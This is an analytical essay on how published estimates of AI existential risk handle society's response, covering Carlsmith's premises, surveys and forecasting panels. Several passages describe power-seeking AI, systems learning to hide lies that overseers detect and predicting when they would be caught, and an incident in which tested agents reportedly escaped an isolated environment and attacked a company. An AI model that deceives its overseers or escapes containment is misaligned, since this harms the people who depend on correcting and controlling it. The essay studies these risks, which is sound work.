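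Lifland and Siegmann also estimated what share of the chance of survival would be lost if half the people working to reduce AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. By this measure, a rise in risk from 20% to 25% is a loss of 5 points out of 80, or 6.25%. Lifland's answer was 3%, and Siegmann's was 0.4%. These losses would lower Lifland's 25% estimate of the chance of survival by less than one percentage point and Siegmann's 56% by about a fifth of a point. Lifland explained that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Ord's view that people's efforts will halve the total risk is far more hopeful, although he was thinking of the response of society as a whole over a century.

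Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog post about the range of opinion on AI risk, gives Lifland's general estimate as 35%, much lower than the 75% risk he saw for Magma's world. If both numbers describe the same event, he must have thought worlds like Magma's were at most about 47% likely, because 47% of 75% is about 35%. If he thought they were 25% likely, his average risk across all other worlds would be about 22%.

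That calculation is only a rough guide to how much he thinks the world will change before AGI. The blog post doesn't define the catastrophe. His general figure may partly reflect other people's opinions, which the 75% excludes, and may also account for the chance that transformative AI arrives much later or never.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known conditional claim about AI risk has no number in it. It comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, as quoted in *Book Review*. The book's central sentence, which Lawfare quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds such a system "using anything remotely like current techniques"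 and with anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. Asked on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares similarly limited his answer to AI built fairly soon, with roughly modern methods and today's level of understanding.

If B is the event that somebody builds superintelligence in this way, the sentence is a claim that P(everyone dies | B) is close to 1. The claim doesn't include an estimate of how likely B is. Someone who accepts it but gives B a 60% chance would put the risk from this source at about 60%. A worldwide ban would make B less likely without affecting the claim. So would a scientific breakthrough, because building AI with a much deeper understanding would no longer count as B.

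"The world will have changed by then" is therefore often an argument that B won't happen, which Yudkowsky and Soares could accept. But the word "remotely" means the change would have to be large. The ordinary alignment techniques that Shah expects to work, improved year by year, would presumably still be something like current ones. Here the two sides do disagree, because Shah thinks such techniques will probably be enough and Yudkowsky and Soares think they will fail.

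The book treats the possibility that the world stops AI development as a separate matter. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* reports that the book's publicity calls for an immediate halt and says that it's "not too late to change course". The last of the book's three parts discusses what to do next, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Before publication, Yudkowsky said in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that somebody has to say what is happening and then see how the world responds. None of these remarks gives a probability that the world will stop.

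Yudkowsky's overall estimate is nonetheless very high. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2023, two years before the book, that he "seems to think" the chance is above 90%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he believes humanity is at the bad end of a logistic success curve, because its response falls short in so many ways that fixing any one of them would do little. A logistic curve is S-shaped, so the same improvement helps far less near the bottom than in the middle. In an invented example, one unit of improvement on a standard logistic curve raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% in the middle, but only from 1.8% to 4.7% starting four units lower. If Yudkowsky sees the problem this way, his estimate already accounts for some response, which he expects to make little difference.

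### How the condition gets lost

The book's title includes "if anyone builds it" but omits the condition that superintelligence is built with present techniques and understanding. BroBible's headline omits that condition too, although the article quotes the whole sentence. The headline also replaces "if" with "once", which makes it sound as if somebody will certainly build superintelligence. Semafor was more careful and described what would happen if companies continue along their current path.

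Reviewers can also overlook that the book's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence by present methods. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objects that a critic treated the book as demanding more than 90% confidence in its claim, when its thesis is only the claim itself. The distinction is fair, but the disagreement remains, since anyone who asserts the claim presumably thinks it very likely. A more basic problem is comparing the book with an ordinary p(doom), which doesn't assume the condition. One opponent of the thesis puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. To compare that figure with the book's claim, readers would need to know how likely he thinks the condition is to be met.

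Lists of estimates make the problem worse because they set numbers side by side with little room for conditions. Astral Codex Ten gave Karnofsky's figure as 50% but noted that he was answering "a somewhat related question". PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* included Karnofsky in 2024 without such a note. It did include the condition on Hinton's estimate, which was for extinction within 30 years "if unregulated". A reader who expects regulation has good reason to lower that figure. If someone copied the number without the condition, the reader could easily mistake it for an unconditional forecast.

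## Estimates built step by step, and where a response enters them

Some forecasters show how they reached their estimate, which makes the conditions it depends on harder to overlook. They divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Readers can then check whether the steps account for the effects of laws, safety research and public alarm.

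Joe Carlsmith built an estimate step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimated about a 5% chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can't control, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. This standard is lower than AGI, because a system could meet it with a few dangerous skills.

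He calls a system "practically aligned" if it won't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually encounters.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
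| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

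Each percentage is conditional on the earlier premises being true, but not on any particular response to the danger. Their product is therefore a forecast, and the six percentages should already reflect how Carlsmith expected people to respond.

### What each premise assumes about people's efforts

Better safety methods would affect premise three. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Whether the same software counts as practically aligned also depends on the world around it. An AI that would seize power if it could get away with it is still practically aligned if monitoring and incentives keep it from ever trying.

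Caution about deployment enters here too, since somebody has to find a misaligned system attractive enough to use. Carlsmith compares AI systems to aircraft. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would mostly stop flying, so crashes would not be an everyday event. He expected regulation, liability, public backlash and fear for their own lives to deter decision-makers from using systems they were unsure of, and ordinary testing to reveal many faults. But he worried about systems that pass their tests and are extremely useful. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, somebody would put these chimpanzees to work despite the danger.

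Carlsmith considers warning shots in his fourth premise. He expected a good number of them before any failure on the scale of a trillion dollars, so the premise comes true only if people have failed to respond adequately. This is his first reason for giving the premise a 35% chance of being false. His other reasons are that the systems may be too limited to do that much damage, and that everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid such a large mistake.

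He put the chance of escape no higher because he doubted that warnings would be enough. Developers may treat only the symptom, so that a system they penalise for lying learns to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting when they would get caught, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer while the danger grows. And some developers may continue even though they know about the problem. He was pessimistic about international coordination, and pointed to the decades between the first scientific consensus on climate change and any adequate response.

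Premise five is about correction after serious harm. Carlsmith imagined that a frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He thought AI systems seeking power would face a world "importantly different from the world of 2021", with much better tools for detecting and containing them. He still gave the premise a 40% probability, because he thought a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from such systems would be in dire trouble.

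A response plays a much smaller part in the first two premises. Carlsmith based the 65% on his forecast of AI progress. He gave premise two a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful. He doesn't mention a law or treaty that stops people from building APS systems in either case, and elsewhere he writes that he has assumed at least some people will "barrel ahead anyway". He clearly accounted for restrictions that follow failures, but there is little sign that he gave much weight to a moratorium before the systems exist. A reader who thinks an early moratorium fairly likely may have grounds to lower Carlsmith's figure, but lowering it only for warning shots and better safety research would be double counting.

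Carlsmith gives no estimate for a world without any response, but his numbers put limits on one. If premises four and five were certain, the product would be 20%, so the chance he gave of things going well at those two steps cuts the risk to about a quarter of that. If premise three were certain too, the product would be 49%. Some of the chance of avoiding catastrophe at these three steps doesn't depend on people's efforts, since alignment may simply be easy and the systems may be too weak to take over. His no-effort figure should therefore lie between 5% and 49%, if the first two premises and the last stay as they are.

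In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. The 20% is the chance that misaligned systems in use go on to cause the catastrophe. That one number has to cover warning shots, regulation and recovery from disasters, and a reader who saw only this version would have a hard time telling that it included any of them.

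### The upward revision and the reviewers

In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%, without reasons or new probabilities for the premises. Faster AI progress can't easily explain the whole change, because setting premise one to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%, and setting the first two to 100% would raise it only to 9.9%. He had probably also become more worried about at least one of the later steps, unless he added a lot for scenarios outside the six premises.

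Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and twelve of the reviews are public. The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Going by the published summary of their main objections, none said Carlsmith had assumed the world would stay as it was in 2021. Several did disagree with him about how well the future world would cope.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, at 0.5%, thought correction would be fairly easy with help from better cybersecurity, control over computing power, and AI itself. An anonymous software engineer, at 2%, expected warning shots to prevent the worst failures and found the climate comparison misleading, since far more parties can emit carbon than will be able to build such an AI. But Soares, at more than 77%, expected civilisation to respond incompetently even if it got warning shots. Daniel Kokotajlo, at 65%, thought that much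 of the optimism depends on warning shots and that suitable ones could fail to occur for many reasons. Neel Nanda, at 9%, wanted Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate step, which would have shown readers how much weight he gave them.

The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave premise three a probability of 0.1%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful for achieving them. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. An estimate like his depends little on the hope that people will respond to the problem, since it would presumably be tiny even if they ignored it.

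### The superforecasters' version

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters. At least 18 people seem to have taken part, judging by the labels on their individual forecasts. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform where other superforecasters joined in, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, set their medians beside his original numbers:

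| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters put the combined probability of the first three premises at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave premises four and five a combined probability of only 1.25%, compared with his 26%. Carlsmith had included the response to warning shots and the correction of failures in those two premises.

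That might mean they expected governments and companies to learn from accidents. Or they might have thought that misaligned systems would be too weak to do so much harm, or that a trillion dollars of damage is much less severe than the loss of all human power. The medians fit any of these views. A commenter on the post asked what the superforecasters had written to justify such low numbers on these two premises. Carlsmith said the written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much, though he lowered his own estimate somewhat because of the disagreement itself.

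Premise six also lowers their figure by more than half compared with Carlsmith's. This difference has no bearing on the response, because he regards the premise as largely a philosophical question about whether a future run by such AI systems would be bad.

The product of the six medians is about 0.2%, which may not match any forecaster's own estimate. The overall median is 1%, about five times as high. This gap needn't be a mistake, because medians don't multiply as one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two successive steps. The first gives 5% and 80%, the second 80% and 5%, and the third 5% and 5%. The median for each step is 5%, and the product of those medians is 0.25%. But the forecasters' own products are 4%, 4% and 0.25%, which have a median of 4%.

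Another known worry is that a chain of many steps biases people towards low answers. They may be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, or may fail to imagine that all the earlier steps have come true. Good Judgment's survey asked about this. The second failure matters most for a response, because a forecaster who reaches premise five should assume that the safety research and early warnings they were counting on have already proved inadequate, and should base any remaining hope on whatever is left.

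### Steps to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could escape. They consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They describe four routes to survival:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
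2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ is the chance that the first route succeeds, s₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first has failed, and so on, then

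P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

The risk is about 66% if each route has a 10% chance of working, 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

The ban has its own number, s₂, so a reader can take it out and see what it was worth. Cappelen and colleagues work through several invented forecasters. The last column below, which is not in their paper, sets the chance of a ban to zero and leaves the other three routes alone:

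| Invented forecaster | Chance of a ban | Risk of destruction | Risk if a ban is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Nobody can do this with Carlsmith's premises, because the 65% and the 40% combine the chance of a ban with several other ways catastrophe might be avoided. Even in the estimate that uses s₂, though, that step covers only a ban. Safety research raises s₃ and investment in monitoring raises s₄, but both numbers also depend on how difficult the problem is. A law that requires safety tests without banning anything has no step of its own.

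The ban is also demanding, since it has to hold for thousands of years. Decision-makers would have to believe that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then stop even though each of them gains by continuing while the others stop. Cappelen and colleagues think public reflection, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or accidents could lead to a ban. Small accidents are likely but probably won't produce a ban, and an accident large enough to produce one is less likely. People must also be able to see that AI caused the accident and that no simple adjustment would have prevented it. The paper cites the end of airship travel after the Hindenburg disaster as an encouraging case, but notes that cars kill over a million people a year and haven't been banned.

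One of their examples shows that the routes can work against each other. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, a ban might have followed. A reader who raises their estimate of the chance of successful oversight may therefore have to lower their estimate of the chance of a ban.

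Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight must have at least a 75% chance of succeeding in the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%. Their argument holds even if a ban is likely, as long as it isn't nearly certain.

### The treaty test

A quick way to find where an estimate allows for a response is to ask which step would have to change if the major powers signed a strong treaty tomorrow that halted the development of more powerful AI and provided for inspections.

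In the survival-stories calculation, the response enters through s₂, the chance of a lasting ban. If the moderate optimist raised s₂ from 50% to 90%, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. If they expected the ban to collapse after 30 years, they would barely change s₂ but might raise s₃ and s₄, because researchers would have 30 more years to work.

Where a treaty enters Carlsmith's argument depends on its terms. A halt to research makes premise one, that it will be possible to build APS systems by 2070, less likely. Penalties weaken the incentives in premise two, and inspections before deployment affect premise four. Carlsmith doesn't mention such a treaty in his reasons for the first two premises, but under premise four he considers international coordination and expects little of it. Because his estimate only runs to 2070, a treaty that held until 2071 and then collapsed would bring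 it close to zero, even if the danger afterwards were as great as ever.

Siegmann's estimate for the imaginary company Magma assumes that Magma's situation has already arisen. A treaty signed tomorrow would make that situation less likely, but it would not change either of the estimate's two steps. An estimate holds a response fixed when the response would change none of its steps, so this one holds a treaty fixed.

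A forecaster who had already allowed for a possible treaty would still revise their estimate once governments signed one, so the fact that a step would change doesn't prove they had forgotten about treaties. To tell whether the original number took a treaty into account, we need the forecaster's reasons, which Carlsmith gives for every premise and a table of medians leaves out.

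## What surveys and forecasting tournaments leave unstated

Surveys usually publish medians without respondents' reasons, so readers who want to know whether an estimate already includes people's response to the danger have to start with the wording of the question. It shows what respondents should have assumed about the years before AGI. It is harder to tell whether they did assume it, and the largest surveys give some grounds for doubt.

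### The AI Impacts question

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI research venues. It asked about half of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

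The question sets no date and mentions neither laws nor safety research. Taken literally, it therefore asks for an all-things-considered estimate.

Elsewhere in the same survey, respondents did have to set people's choices aside. For 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, they estimated when a well-funded laboratory could build an AI that does the task, ignoring whether the laboratory would choose to. They also estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For this question, they had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

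None of these instructions applies to the extinction question, which suggests that AI Impacts wanted an unconditional forecast. But the question came at the end of the survey, and respondents who had spent a quarter of an hour imagining undisrupted progress may have kept imagining it when they answered.

It is hard to tell how much the instruction about disruption mattered, even where it applied. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. When AI Impacts instead asked about every occupation, without that instruction, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues mention that respondents may have expected major disruption to science unless told otherwise. If so, at least some researchers consider disruption without being prompted. But the occupation questions also made people consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver,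 and that alone could explain the later date. The gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio.

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 72% wanted more of it in 2024. These answers don't show what respondents expected to happen, since a researcher may want more safety work without expecting to get it.

Two survey questions from 2023 come closer to a forecast of safety progress. The median respondent thought it unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. For 2043, the median respondent saw an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Respondents may have expected explanations to become more reliable, although "at least some" is also an easier standard than "typical". We can't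 tell from these answers whether they accounted for any such improvement when they estimated the risk of extinction.

### What different wordings did to the answers

The other half of the respondents in 2023 answered one of two variants of the extinction question. AI Impacts assigned the variants at random, so any difference between the groups should come from the wording or from chance.

| What respondents estimated the probability of | Respondents | Median | Mean |
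|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second variant describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median is twice as high, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians with much smaller groups. A specific story about losing control may be easier to believe than a general statement about AI. Some respondents may also have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated what would follow. If so, they assumed, without being asked to, that one important kind of safety work had failed.

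Nearly everyone received a fourth question, with instructions to assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for an extremely bad outcome (such as human extinction) was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Anyone who doubts that such machines will ever exist should normally give a higher probability here than in the first variant, which doesn't assume they will, but the mean was lower than in that variant. Dividing 100% among several outcomes probably pushes people towards smaller numbers, and less capable AI could also cause a disaster, so the lower mean doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Still, if a stated condition had so little apparent effect on the answers, one shouldn't assume that respondents carefully averaged over laws and treaties that the questions never mentioned.

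Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the result is robust because all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%. That is a good answer to the claim that hardly any AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it is less helpful for finding out what the estimates include. A change of wording moved the median by a factor of two, the same factor by which Ord thinks people's efforts will reduce total existential risk.

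Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others that found a much larger effect. College graduates who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. Grace and colleagues doubt that such examples would lower AI researchers' answers so drastically, because researchers are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the surveys frame the question.

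Grace also reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. She uses this to show that worried specialists aren't responsible for the result. It also means that many answers came from people who had discussed the subject a few times at most. They probably didn't consider how likely an international treaty was, and may have estimated the risk in whatever future first came to mind.

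*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted the AI Impacts question in a way that bears on people's response, by adding a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the 5% median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. We can't attribute the whole difference to the added word, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the wording by adding the same parenthesis for a random half of its respondents.

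### From 5% to 10%

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, the median answer to the main question rose to 10%. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

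The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of them change their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did, with the three variants combined. The mean for the main question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

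The rise also doesn't show what people had become more pessimistic about. They may have come to think AI is more dangerous, or that governments will handle it badly. They also expected machines that can do every task to arrive five years sooner than the 2023 respondents had, which would leave less time for anyone to respond.

By the time the survey's organisers published these answers in September 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, in July, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. Amodei had also called for slower AI development that September, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had agreed. Nobody who took the survey knew about these particular events, but a researcher who expected accidents and calls for restraint could have taken them into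 account when answering in 2024.

Taken literally, an unqualified question asks for an all-things-considered estimate, but we don't know how many respondents gave one. Suppose two researchers both think the risk is 20% if nobody responds to it and 10% once they allow for the response they expect. One writes 10%, as the question requires. The other imagines AI steadily improving while everything else stays the same, and writes 20%. Their answers differ even though they agree about the risk. The literal reading is still the better default, so the hope that people will respond to the risk is not by itself a good reason to lower a published estimate of 10%.

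Before running its survey, AI Impacts asks test respondents to say aloud what they think each question means. Testers could also ask them what they assumed about governments and safety research.

### The persuasion tournament

Forecasting tournaments give people more time to consider a question and more reason to answer it exactly as written. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, participants worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately. They also had incentives to share their best arguments, because the institute wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other.

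*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the figure press reports tend to quote. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

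Superforecasters probably treated this as a request for a plain forecast. They earn their reputation on questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, which resolve the same way whether the outcome is due to a new law, a technical failure or luck. A forecaster who ignores how governments are likely to react will do badly on many of these questions. AI researchers seldom practice on them.

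Even so, we can't infer from the 0.38% estimate how much reaction superforecasters expected. They may have trusted governments to step in, or thought AI would stay too weak this century to kill everyone. Their low medians on Carlsmith's later premises are ambiguous in the same way.

The participants' track record doesn't settle which group to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Those questions test short-range judgment, and nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 in time for the forecasters to learn from the result. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute returned to the disagreement with a smaller group of sceptical and concerned forecasters.

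### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now also questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. The panel's 10% and 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 come from its round of May and June 2026. That round also covered two earlier dates:

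| Catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. That is AGI, so this scenario leaves about four years to respond before it arrives. Most of the 10% falls after 2030, so it also reflects how panel members expect people to cope once AGI exists. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and AGI may arrive decades later or not at all. The difference between the two columns combines the danger of having AGI at all with the danger of having little time to prepare, so readers can't tell from it how much the extra time lowers the risk.

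Some panel members were counting on warning events to lead to protective rules, but the panel's forecasts suggest that a very visible warning may come too late in the rapid scenario. The panel gave at most about a one-in-four chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. However, rapid progress would presumably make such an event more likely, and governments might react to something smaller.

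The median expert put the chance that a major government restricts an AI release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A forecast of the risk and a forecast of the response don't together show how much the response would reduce the risk. Suppose one person holds both median views, a 10% risk under rapid progress and a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030, and would keep the 50% if progress were rapid. The 10% is then halfway between the risk with a restriction and the risk without one. Those two risks could be 5% and 15%, or 1% and 19%, or both 10% if the person thinks the restriction would achieve nothing. The institute could find out only by asking for the risk given a restriction.

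Turning the panel's conditional figures into a forecast also requires the probability of rapid progress. An early LEAP report presented 23% as the average expert's probability that progress by 2030 would best match the rapid scenario, but the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. The institute corrected its wording after critics noticed the error, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Multiplying the 10% by 23% would therefore give a number that no member of the panel had endorsed.

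### Asking about safeguards separately

In 2025, the institute showed how to obtain the missing figures for a narrower danger. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* examines whether large language models could help someone cause an epidemic. For the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under several conditions.

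| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Language models reach certain stated abilities | 1.5% |
| The same abilities, with safeguards in place | About 0.4% |

One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The safeguards included protections built into the models and a law requiring companies that make genetic material to screen their orders. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' estimates fell back close to the baseline with these safeguards in place.

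The three figures show the added risk and the effect of the safeguards separately. The stated abilities add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, and the safeguards remove about 1.1 of them. Someone who accepts both estimates and gives the safeguards a 50% chance of being in place should forecast an annual risk of 0.95% once models have the abilities. Someone more hopeful about legislation can raise the 50% without guessing what the experts assumed about it. The first condition is no longer purely hypothetical, because the institute's work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that models had already reached some of the abilities.

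These figures measure what experts believe safeguards would do, and the experts could be wrong. Active Site, a research group, later provided a partial check with a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute had people forecast the result. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of an outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together once people had also seen one another's forecasts. Four months of argument in the persuasion tournament had produced no such convergence. The trial tested laboratory skill, though, so it provides little evidence about whether screening orders would stop an attacker.

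The same approach would be harder to apply to AGI. Anyone can check whether a country requires orders for genetic material to be screened. "Governments respond to the danger of AI" could mean many things, so the organisers would have to choose one response, such as a treaty with inspections, and leave out the others.

It would still be worth doing, partly because the answers would reveal how people had understood the plain question. An organiser could ask each person for four numbers: the plain risk of AI takeover, the risk with the treaty, the risk without it, and the chance that governments sign it. Suppose someone gives 10% for the plain risk, 4% with the treaty, 10% without it, and a 30% chance of the treaty. Averaging the two conditional risks gives

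0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%

This person's overall estimate was 10%, but that is the risk without a treaty. Accounting for the chance of a treaty would have lowered it to 8.2%.

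## How to adjust an estimate without counting the same hope twice

A reader may agree with a forecaster about how dangerous AI is but expect governments and companies to do more, or less, about it than the forecaster does. That reader can use a little algebra to work out how far to adjust the forecast. The size of the adjustment depends on how much they disagree about the response. If they expect the same changes, no adjustment is needed, however large those changes are.

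### The correction

Suppose that people either respond to the danger or don't. Let b be the risk of catastrophe without a response, a the risk with one, and q the forecaster's probability that the response will happen. The forecast is then

P = (1 − q)b + qa = b − q(b − a)

The expression on the right starts from the risk without a response and takes off part of b − a, which is the most that a response could achieve. A reader who accepts b and a but gives the response a probability of q′ should believe

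P′ = b − q′(b − a)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the correction:

P′ = P − (q′ − q)(b − a)

In the smoke-alarm example, b is 10 in 10,000, a is 4 in 10,000, and the friend's q is one half, so the forecast is 7 in 10,000. A neighbour has seen the family comparing alarms in a shop and thinks they are five-sixths likely to buy one. The friend's forecast already includes a one-half chance that they will, so the neighbour should adjust only for the extra third. The difference between b and a is 6 in 10,000, and taking a third of that off the forecast lowers it from 7 to 5 in 10,000.

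If q′ equals q, the forecast does not change, even if both people are sure that the world will be very different by the time AGI arrives. If the reader thinks a response is less likely than the forecaster does, the estimate should go up. The estimate can never fall below a, the risk when a response is certain. An adjusted figure lower than a is therefore a sign of double counting, because it subtracts more risk than the response could remove.

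### Christiano's figures

Christiano's 50% chance of AI takeover without any policy effort and his 22% forecast can serve as b and P. He didn't estimate the risk if an adequate response were certain, so assume for illustration that a is 10%. His implied probability of a response is then

q = (b − P) / (b − a) = 28 / 40 = 70%

Readers who accept these numbers could do several things with them:

| What the reader does | Result |
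|---|---|
| Agrees that a response is 70% likely | 22% |
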